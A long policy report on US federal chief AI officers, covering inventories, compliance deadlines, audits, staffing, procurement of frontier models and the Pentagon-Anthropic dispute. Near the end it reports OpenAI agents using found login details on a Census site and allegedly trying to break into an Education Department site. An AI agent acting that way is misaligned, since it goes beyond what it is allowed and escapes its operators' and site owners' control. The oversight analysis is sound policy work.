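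Agencies did not expect to need many waivers. Langevin found that the Labor Department and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, anticipated none. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. In April 2026 the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Its CAIO had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

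Waivers are rare, but this is less reassuring than it looks because an agency that wants to avoid the required practices has good reason to reclassify the use as not high-impact instead. A waiver needs the CAIO's personal decision, covers only the practices it names, and comes up for renewal every year. Another official can make the written determination that a use is not high-impact, which exempts the use from all seven practices.

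### What the inventories show

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses from 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories. That was five times the 2023 total, which came from 21 agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, rebuilt from OMB's data file, puts the 2025 total at 3,611, of which 445 were high-impact. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, give the same figures.

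Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) also reports 3,611 use cases but gives 56 submitting agencies. The other 15 may have filed only the common commercial uses, or reported that they had none. The article reports a 105% rise in a year, where others report about 70%, because it started from an early 2024 count of 1,757. Officials later raised that count to 2,133, according to FedScoop.

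Agencies had deployed 1,040 of the 3,611 uses they reported and retired 314, and most of the rest were pilots or still in preparation. Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA said its count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it listed research and development projects it had previously left out. But the inventories omit the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and, as Brookings notes, the AI projects of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

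The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and the Justice Department reported 114. The Department of Health and Human Services reported only two high-impact uses among its 447 AI uses, which FedScoop found surprising for an agency with a public health mission. NASA, which reported one, said most of its AI was still in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight.

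According to AI Analytics, agencies gave no information about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses and reported an established appeals process for only 16. These figures overstate the problem because OMB requires this information only for fully deployed uses. Even among deployed high-impact uses, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some required information. However, agencies first published these inventories in January 2026, more than two months before the deadline for putting the practices in place, and a blank field does not prove that the agency skipped the work.

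Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses classed as serious in 2024, agencies kept 175 in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. They upgraded eight others. The change of category in 2025 therefore did not lead to wholesale reclassification, though the downgrades included tools that help sort threats reported to the FBI.

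### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. OMB had earlier granted year-long extensions for 206 uses under similar rules in M-24-10, after agencies cited difficulties with independent evaluations and impact assessments, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024).

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the new deadline. The replies below, from April 2026, appear beside what the agencies' inventories showed.

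| Agency | Its reply | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Safeguard information for all 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others withdrawn from deployment |
| Labor | It had paused or ended any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring rules unfinished; independent review not completed |
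| State | It had decommissioned no AI uses | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was checking its uses and would correct any problems | One system reclassified as not high-impact; requirements incomplete for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | None | Two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant reclassified as not high-impact |
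| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | None | No update |

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024 and that it was "pretty concerning" if some still struggled to report progress. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse because the department had known the deadline was coming.

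Homeland Security published its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department filled in most of the missing safeguard information but also reclassified or withdrew several tools. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) returned a licence-plate capture tool to pilot status, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. It is hard to see how drivers could opt out of such a pilot.

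Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the same civil liberties group, criticised both changes but praised the department for reclassifying an airport screening tool as high-impact and for detailing the risks of a translation tool for immigration interviews. He added that ICE had been using the translation tool for a year before the inventory recorded that use. ICE also retired a model that scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. FedScoop did not report the reason, so the retirement may have been unrelated to OMB's deadline. The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions before publication.

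The Justice Department still had no updated inventory in August. In January the FBI, part of the department, had listed nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed any of the risk requirements for them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Katie Noyes, the bureau's chief AI officer, said that a review board tested every use and that the bureau had approved 139 uses, up from the 50 in its January inventory. A spokesperson said the additional uses would appear in the next annual inventory, which is all OMB requires, but did not explain the missing safeguards.

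### Audits

Agencies write their own inventories, so audits are an important outside check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory until spring 2026, although it had used machine learning since at least 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Agency officials told GAO that all 21 uses on an internal 2024 list had been "decommissioned, never deployed, or paused" by March 2025, FedScoop reported. OMB also requires agencies to report planned uses and those they ended within the past year, so this does not excuse the omission. GAO recommended that the agency adopt policies to ensure it complies with the reporting requirements, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026).

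GAO (2026) also concluded that OMB's guidance on AI and privacy did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified.

The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to GAO, but it did not have to disclose 65 of them publicly because they were either too sensitive or research. GAO also found that the agency's inventory left out some AI uses. This may explain why the whole Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, listed four high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, while TIGTA later examined five deployed high-impact uses at the IRS alone.

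All five helped the IRS decide which cases to work on, much as the invented fraud screen would. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that TIGTA found no documented impact assessment for two of them. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Four had no records of data-quality testing. IRS staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use, but had kept records in different ways. All five drew on a data warehouse whose web page advised users not to use it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

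IRS managers said that, as of July 2026, the Treasury had not given them guidance on carrying out M-25-21. The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations and agreed to finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to comply or switch the AI off.

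## What authority, time and staff the officers have

Paras Malik was the Treasury's chief AI officer while IRS managers waited for the department's guidance on M-25-21. He was also counselor to the Treasury secretary. His second job may have had nothing to do with the delay, but most CAIOs have other work. Many also have small budgets, and their formal powers are narrower than the title suggests.

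### Rank and formal powers

OMB's minimum rank for a CAIO depends on the size of the agency. At the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, including the cabinet departments and NASA, the CAIO must belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers, or hold an equivalent rank. At smaller agencies the minimum is GS-14, the second highest grade on the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff. OMB had asked for GS-15, the highest grade, in M-24-10. A GS-14 may know a lot about AI but could easily be junior to the head of the programme whose system is in question.

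Large agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the CAIO is vice-chair. If the head of the fraud programme at the fictional benefits agency refused to change the fraud screen, the CAIO could take the dispute to the chair, who outranks them both.

In the rest of the job, the officer advised more than commanded. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024), a brief for the National Fair Housing Alliance, counts 21 duties in M-24-10: ten on coordinating the agency's use of AI, four on promoting innovation and seven on managing risk. The officer advised the chief financial officer on what the work would cost but did not control the money. The officer also helped other officials evaluate each system's Authorization to Operate, the formal permission that a federal information system needs before it runs.

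The CAIO's clearest powers over a particular system are granting waivers and overturning a finding that a use is not high-impact. The power to overturn findings is the stronger check on an agency.

In May 2024, as agencies were filling these posts, the privacy lawyer Jules Polonetsky warned that the roles "can just be for show" unless CAIOs have tools, staff and real authority, according to Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024). Polonetsky had been chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and then AOL.

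OMB also convenes a council of CAIOs. It guarantees seats only to the large agencies, so the officer at a small body such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission may not have one. The council coordinates AI work across agencies and promotes shared tools. It will lapse five years after its creation unless OMB's director extends it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. OMB gave itself 90 days from April 2025 to set up the council, so without an extension it should expire around the middle of 2030.

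### Who holds the post

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of 266 agencies, found that 80 had publicly named a CAIO by 20 October 2024, including all 24 large agencies. The study counted only public disclosures, so the other 186 may have had one without announcing it.

Of the 80 officers the researchers found, 89% already had another significant job. Chief information officers made up 29% and chief data officers 15%. Only one agency had brought in someone from outside government. The researchers identified technology experience outside government for 45 of the officers, but only a minority of those 45 appeared to have worked in fields focused on AI.

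OMB's M-24-10 required no particular degree or years of experience, and agencies chose very different people. Petrosyan and Akinwumi found that the housing department's CAIO had a business degree and had been its chief financial officer. The officer at the Federal Housing Finance Agency had about 17 years of technology experience, and the one at the General Services Administration had a doctorate in hazard and disaster management. Credentials are an imperfect guide, because a former finance chief may know better than a data scientist how to get a department to stop paying for something.

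The officers became harder to identify after the change of administration. The Biden White House had published a list on AI.gov, but it was no longer public in 2025, so FedScoop tried to rebuild it in *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump*. It identified 17 of roughly two dozen officers with council seats. Five were also chief information officers, five had data leadership jobs and three were chief technology officers. The Justice and Interior departments declined to name theirs, and four other agencies did not respond.

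As of 19 October 2026, GovCIO Media & Research could not name a current officer at six of the 25 agencies on its roster: Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It listed the officers at seven others as acting. The six posts are not necessarily vacant. Homeland Security's new acting chief information officer, for example, may also have taken on the AI post. But a claimant, a reporter or a congressional aide would have trouble finding out who is responsible for AI at these agencies.

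Turnover is high too. In July 2026, GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* listed eight cabinet departments whose CAIO also held another role. Three of those officers, at Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development, had left the post by mid-October. The health department has had at least three officers since Trump returned to office. One of them was a Yale undergraduate when the department chose him, according to a Politico report that FedScoop cited.

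FedScoop's 2025 article named nine officers whose agencies also appear on the 2026 roster, and only four of them still have the job. This is a small sample, and FedScoop did not choose it at random.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026), a study of 27 former officers, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. That fits with how agencies fill the post. If a chief data officer takes it on as a second title for a year or two and then moves to another data job, federal AI oversight has not become a career of its own. At least 27 people have already left the post, which is more than the number of large agencies.

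### Time, money and staff

Agencies also merge other senior technology jobs. GovCIO Media & Research found overlaps among the chief technology posts, including those for information, data, AI and security, in at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments.

Another common figure is that 30% of federal chief data officers were also CAIOs in 2025. It comes from *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey*, which Deloitte ran with the Data Foundation, a non-profit. They sent the survey to 189 people and about 23 (12%) responded, so the 30% represents at most seven people. Officials with both jobs may also have been less likely to find time to respond.

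Taka Ariga, who was chief AI officer, chief data officer and director of enterprise data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management at the same time, told GovCIO Media & Research that merging posts can speed up decisions and make accountability clearer. A small agency may also lack the budget or legal authority for another senior post. Nick Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, said a combined officer understands the data that determines whether an AI system will work. In the fraud example, this person would probably know that only 2% of claims are fraudulent, and would be suspicious of a supplier's test in which half were.

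The disadvantage of combined posts is the lack of time. Ariga said that while his responsibilities multiplied, "time did not", and that constantly handling urgent problems could leave too little time for strategic thinking. He also said that without authority and capable teams, combined posts can become titles that exist "more for optics than impactful outcomes".

Few officers have had much money to hire such teams. Wang and colleagues read the agencies' budget requests for the 2025 fiscal year and found that 65% had not specifically asked for AI funding, though they noted that budget uncertainty may have contributed. Those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to support the CAIO's office, enough to pay for perhaps one or two experienced employees. The exception was the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, but that sum covers the department's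 AI initiatives as well as oversight. Of 42 agencies that had published compliance plans, 28 identified barriers to responsible use of AI, most commonly a lack of resources, skilled staff and technical infrastructure.

The government then lost many of the people it had just hired. About a quarter of its AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many recent hires were still on probation and easier to dismiss when mass cuts began in February 2025. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 in total, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*.

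In Deloitte's survey, 57% of chief data officers said they had five or fewer full-time staff, up from 36% a year earlier. Few officers replied, so the size of the change is uncertain. The share who worked with the private sector at least monthly fell from 72% to 57%, and Deloitte worried that the government would lose track of what companies' technology can do. A chief data officer who is also the CAIO needs that knowledge to judge new models.

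Meanwhile, the work has grown. Federal AI contracts rose from 961 in 2024 to 1,743 in 2026, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). Any new duties would add to that work.

Staff shortages also weaken safeguards that rely on human oversight. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department IT official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If that is true of any high-impact use, M-25-21 requires the department to find the staff, get a waiver or switch the system off. The department's CAIO, who is also its chief data officer, would have to make sure it did one of these.

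### Promoting AI and policing it

OMB has always wanted CAIOs both to promote AI and to limit its use. Under M-24-10, the officer had to advocate for the benefits of AI, inside the agency and to the public, and set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. The Trump administration kept both duties but put more weight on promotion. M-25-21, as quoted by MeriTalk, says officers should "champion their agency's AI goals".

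The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) proposed that officers combine their two jobs by promoting lower-risk AI and reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. This makes sense for clear cases, such as a tool that summarises meeting notes, which poses little risk to most people. It helps less with borderline systems, because someone still has to decide which group they belong in.

Denford and colleagues call the Biden approach "governance-led adoption" and the Trump approach "adoption-led governance". They think officers' success now depends mainly on getting systems into use, and that legal and oversight staff, who once set the pace of deployment, may have to support it instead. They also think the officers could gain status by moving closer to the agency's main work.

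Their personnel evidence is weaker than their reading of the policy. They compared 17 members of Biden's council with nine of Trump's and found that 89% of the Trump group came from government jobs, against 19% of the Biden group. But they classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining and Trump's by their current job, which could explain much of the gap. Their Trump list also includes Jonathan Mayer, who, according to GovCIO Media & Research, left the Justice Department's CAIO post in early 2025.

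The fraud example shows why combining the roles is a worry. Suppose the benefits agency judges its CAIO by how many AI systems it has running. The fraud screen adds to that total as soon as it goes live, and it goes live sooner if nobody classes it as high-impact. The officer's performance review would not count the 9,800 honest claimants whom the screen wrongly flags. An officer who is also chief information officer may have bought the system.

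Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics argued that promotion had weakened its safety work, and Congress gave the two jobs to different agencies. A CAIO who both promotes AI and manages its risks has a similar conflict of interest, although the commission regulated outside companies and a CAIO supervises colleagues.

There is also a good argument for keeping the roles together. Programme staff have a reason to talk early to an officer who can help them get data, money for a pilot or a better contract. If the fraud team comes to the CAIO before signing with a supplier, the officer can insist on a test with a realistic mix of claims, which costs little at that stage. An officer who only enforced rules might not hear about the screen until the agency had paid for it. Programme staff might also take objections more seriously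 from someone who usually helps them.

Compliance was also patchy under the Biden rules, when OMB extended deadlines for 206 uses, so the newer emphasis on adoption cannot be the whole explanation. Lack of time and staff is probably a bigger problem in most agencies than the officer's conflicting duties. That conflict matters most when an agency decides whether a system is high-impact. A second opinion on that decision would help without splitting the post. Under M-24-10, CAIOs were similarly told to coordinate with privacy and civil rights officials when identifying serious uses.

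### Bills to write the post into law

The requirement to have a CAIO rests on OMB's memorandum, so a future administration could drop it without asking Congress.

In July 2023, before Biden's order, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, tried to give the position a firmer legal basis. Their AI LEAD Act would have required each agency to have a chief AI officer and created a council of these officers by statute. A Senate committee approved the bill that month, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley reused the short title in September 2025 for an unrelated bill on AI companies' liability for harm caused by their products, so news about "the AI LEAD Act" may refer to that bill instead.

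Wang and colleagues described support for the post as bipartisan, and presidents of both parties have since backed it. But when GovCIO Media & Research updated its roster in October 2026, it traced the requirement to Biden's order and Trump's memorandum and mentioned no statute.

A law would protect the post from a change of president, but it would not necessarily give the officers more time or staff. Congress created chief data officers in a law that took effect in 2019. In Deloitte's survey six years later, 67% of respondents still named money as a main need. Respondents also asked for clearer guidance on where their authority ended and the CAIO's began.

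## What happens when an agency adopts a frontier model

Unclear boundaries between officials' roles matter most when an agency buys something new. Suppose the benefits agency wants to rent a frontier model to summarise claimants' medical records. Contracting officers, security staff, lawyers and the CAIO may all examine the purchase before claims examiners use the model, and most of them will ask whether the model suits the agency. Someone worried about frontier risk would also ask whether it could help a criminal attack an electricity company, and whether it sometimes acts outside its instructions.

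### Price, data and fitness for the task

The agency would probably buy the model through the General Services Administration (GSA), whose Multiple Award Schedule is a set of long-term contracts that other agencies can use, with prices and terms already negotiated. Price need not be an obstacle at first, since GSA announced deals in August 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for one dollar.

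A supplier can charge little at first and raise its price once staff depend on the product. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) requires agencies to seek terms that make it practical to switch suppliers, such as portable data and transparent pricing. Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. OMB wants agencies to buy American AI where they can.

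M-25-22 covers AI contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025. The exemption for common commercial products applies here too. OMB explained that a word processor that corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but one used mainly for its AI functions would probably not be. A rented frontier model is clearly covered.

A team from across the agency must help plan the purchase and list its potential risks. OMB suggests including people with expertise in procurement, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, law and several other fields, but does not mention the CAIO. The team must consider risks to nine principles for government use of AI that Trump set out in a 2020 order. Where practicable, it must also make an initial judgment on whether the agency is likely to put the system to a high-impact use. M-25-22 mentions CAIOs only in reference to their council, which periodically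 reviews how agencies handle data ownership and intellectual property.

The agency then tests the model as far as practicable. For independent evaluations, it must use data it has defined itself. That data should resemble the real data and stay hidden from the supplier. Say the benefits agency has the model summarize 500 old medical files and finds a wrong date in 12 of the summaries. At that rate, 200,000 claims would produce about 4,800 summaries with a wrong date.

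OMB says the aim of this testing is to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the supplier's product. That could in principle include the ability to attack computer systems, but OMB is concerned with whether the product suits the agency's purpose.

OMB's advice is weaker on what happens after the purchase. An agency might buy a chatbot only to summarise text, and the supplier might later update it so that it can open files and edit records by itself. OMB says agencies should consider requiring notice of such additions. It also encourages them to make suppliers return to an earlier version if a new one falls short of performance standards, but an agency could sign a contract with neither term.

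### Neutrality and the developer's documents

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. LLMs are the kind of model behind most chatbots. That December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, gave agencies detailed instructions.

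The agency must ask the supplier for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and the model, system or data cards. Developers use these cards to describe how they trained and tested a model and what risks they found. For a frontier model, the system card often includes results from tests of whether the model can help people make weapons or attack computers. The benefits agency could therefore receive evidence about frontier risk in its ordinary paperwork.

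OMB asks for the documents so that agencies can judge truthfulness and neutrality. If an agency needs to know more, OMB suggests asking about things like content filters, red-teaming for bias, and training done abroad. But a footnote lets agencies use the documents more broadly when they compare offers, as long as the solicitation lists the relevant factors. An agency could therefore prefer a developer with better safeguards against misuse, though OMB doesn't ask it to.

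Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is equally a problem for dangerous capabilities, because the agency would have only the developer's account of its own tests. An agency that buys through a reseller may not get even that account. OMB acknowledges that what the agency can learn in that case depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

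If a supplier breaks the neutrality terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract. OMB gives CAIOs no role in any of this. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

### GSA's standard terms

GSA also published the final version of a standard clause for its LLM contracts on 28 September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when an LLM is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data directly. The benefits agency's purchase would meet both conditions.

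Some of GSA's terms come closer to addressing frontier risk than anything in M-25-22 or M-26-04. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the supplier must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, "safety" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time.

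Other contract terms are relevant to AI agents. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers must give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention. When a system works through several steps, the supplier must also provide a summary of the steps the system records. That summary could help the benefits agency's staff notice if its model opened files it had no reason to open.

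GSA has reserved the right to test models for safety but has not promised to do so. Safety tests would not necessarily cover dangerous capabilities, since an assessor might check only whether the chatbot gives harmful advice to its user. A supplier that discovers it has materially violated the clause must notify the contracting officer, not the CAIO.

### Security authorization and the CAIO's review

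The model also needs an authorization to operate, granted by an official who is concerned with the security of the agency's own information and systems. GSA's clause helps by generally restricting government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized cloud services.

Security authorization matters more if the model will work as an agent. A careful official would limit which files it can open and its ability to send anything outside the agency. Those limits would reduce the damage if the model ignored its instructions, but the agency could not use them to estimate how likely that was.

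The CAIO's procedures then apply to each planned use. If examiners will rely on the summaries to decide claims, the use is high-impact, and M-25-21 requires testing, an impact assessment and monitoring. The table lists the stages alongside the two questions about frontier risk.

| Stage | Main checks | Who decides | Dangerous capabilities | Agents acting outside instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
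| Purchase (M-25-22) | Price, data rights, ease of switching, accuracy | Contracting staff, advised by a team | No required check | Only if the agency tests the model on an agent's tasks |
| Neutrality (M-26-04) | Truthfulness and political bias | Contracting staff | The developer's documents may report them | The developer's documents may report them |
| GSA clause | Data handling, guardrails, oversight | Contracting officers | The government may test for "safety" | Suppliers must summarise recorded steps |
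| Authorization | Security of the agency's data and systems | An authorizing official | No required check | The official can limit the model's access |
| Review of high-impact uses (M-25-21) | Effects on the people concerned | Programme officials; the CAIO can overturn some findings | No required check | Testing and monitoring of the agency's own use |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency can also refuse to deal with a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over who could limit the military's use of its Claude models.

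In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The determination barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's contracts, including work that other companies do for the department.

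The dispute also affected civilian agencies, because the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). If the benefits agency had chosen Claude, it would have had to stop using the model, however well it summarised medical records.

Hegseth relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. One of the statutes, the defence procurement law 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that Hegseth had used this law unlawfully and issued a permanent injunction against the designation. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful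 retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think a supplier needed hostile intent to pose such a risk. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

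The Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found that the order resulted from the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy. The Pentagon had not followed the required procedure before excluding the company, but the majority excused this as a harmless error.

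In mid-November 2026, the FASCSA designation was still in force and Anthropic was contesting the ruling. The California injunction still applied to the other designation. Pentagon contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq.

Hegseth made the decision. FASCSA calls for a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer before the agency head acts, but gives a CAIO no role. An official who was both CIO and CAIO would take part only as CIO.

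The Pentagon was worried that Claude would refuse an order, whereas people concerned about misuse usually worry that a model will help outsiders cause a disaster. A developer's limits on use are one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after a customer buys it. If the government can exclude a company for insisting on them, other developers may be less willing to insist. The Pentagon can reply that the law and elected officials should determine what the armed forces do, and that a commander needs to know the software will work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could extend a power associated with hostile or compromised suppliers to domestic ones whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

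### Buying a model for its cyber skills

Sometimes an agency wants a model for an ability that would be dangerous if criminals had it. Suppose the benefits agency wants to find flaws in its payment software before criminals do. The best model for that job would also be useful to the criminals, so its developer might vet every customer, including the agency, before offering the full version.

OMB's purchasing rules would not prevent the agency from buying the model, and they contain no test of whether an agency can be trusted with one. GSA's requirement that suppliers report weakened guardrails would not help much either, because the agency would be asking for a version with fewer restrictions. The official who authorizes the system would therefore have to do most of the risk assessment, including who may use the model and what would happen if an outsider took over a user's account.

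The CAIO would have the use listed in the agency's inventory. The use would probably not be high-impact if the model only gave programmers a list of flaws and they decided how to fix them, since no claimant's rights would depend directly on the output. If the model changed the payment software itself, a mistake could stop people's benefits, so the case for calling the use high-impact would be much stronger.

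Executive Order 14409 gives officials other than CAIOs the job of measuring models' cyber capabilities, and some federal bodies get access to models before release. Neither arrangement depends on the CAIO of an agency that wants to use the model.

### Agents that the agencies were not using

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, drawing on the New York Times, describes three incidents from that summer. One agent used login details it had found online to retrieve public information from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. Others shared public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, said an agent had tried and failed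 to break into the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

OpenAI confirmed the Census Bureau and SEC incidents and said it was still investigating the Education Department incident. It denied that any of the three was a breach. Transluce found more activity affecting the Justice and Commerce Departments and websites in five states, but some of it could not be firmly linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

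The known damage was slight. The SEC was not aware of any unauthorised access to non-public information, the Commerce Department said the census data was already public, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. But OpenAI's agents, which the agencies had not chosen to use, had done things on government websites that the company did not expect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing its agents' use of the internet during training and testing.

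No CAIO had a formal role in the matter, because M-25-21 covers only AI that an agency uses. Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information systems, and in practice security staff do that work whether the intruder is a person or a program. OpenAI decided when to tell the agencies. It said it had notified them "in recent weeks", and Altman admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June without permission. OpenAI informed the Australian authorities on 10 September.

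Under GSA's final clause, a contract with OpenAI probably would not have brought the news sooner. The supplier must report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, but only if they affect the model used under the contract and may put government data at risk. An incident involving an agent in one of the developer's own training runs would normally fall outside that duty. Mondaq reports that GSA's June 2026 draft covered any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data. That wording might have covered more incidents, although it was also meant to protect government data.

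### Purchasing as a lever on developers

An agency can make safety a condition of buying a model. So far, agencies have mostly used contracts to protect their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and discourage political bias, though GSA's terms on guardrails and agents go further. None of these terms requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to change what it sells to anyone else.

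The history of GSA's clause gives some idea of how suppliers react. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), banned AI components that foreign entities had made or controlled, and gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Industry objected, and GSA dropped the ban in its June draft. It also withdrew the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

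*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints in August, among them the potential exclusion of open-source AI. In the final version, GSA replaced detailed neutrality rules with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity. But the clause still overrides suppliers' own commercial terms, and GSA strengthened its power to suspend use. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

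GSA was negotiating over data, neutrality and foreign control, so the episode doesn't show how developers would respond to stricter demands on frontier safety. Their response would probably depend on what compliance cost them and how much federal business they could lose. Frontier developers also sell to businesses and consumers around the world, so they depend less on federal sales than makers of fighter aircraft do.

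The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most about $100 million a year. That would be half of one percent of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $20 billion. If an agency asked this developer to delay a new model by a month, and the model was expected to bring in a tenth of its sales, the delay would cost about $167 million in revenue. That is more than a year of the contract, so the developer would have good reason to refuse. Sharing the results of safety tests it had already run would cost very little. On these invented sales figures, a federal buyer could expect to get information from a developer but not to delay a release.

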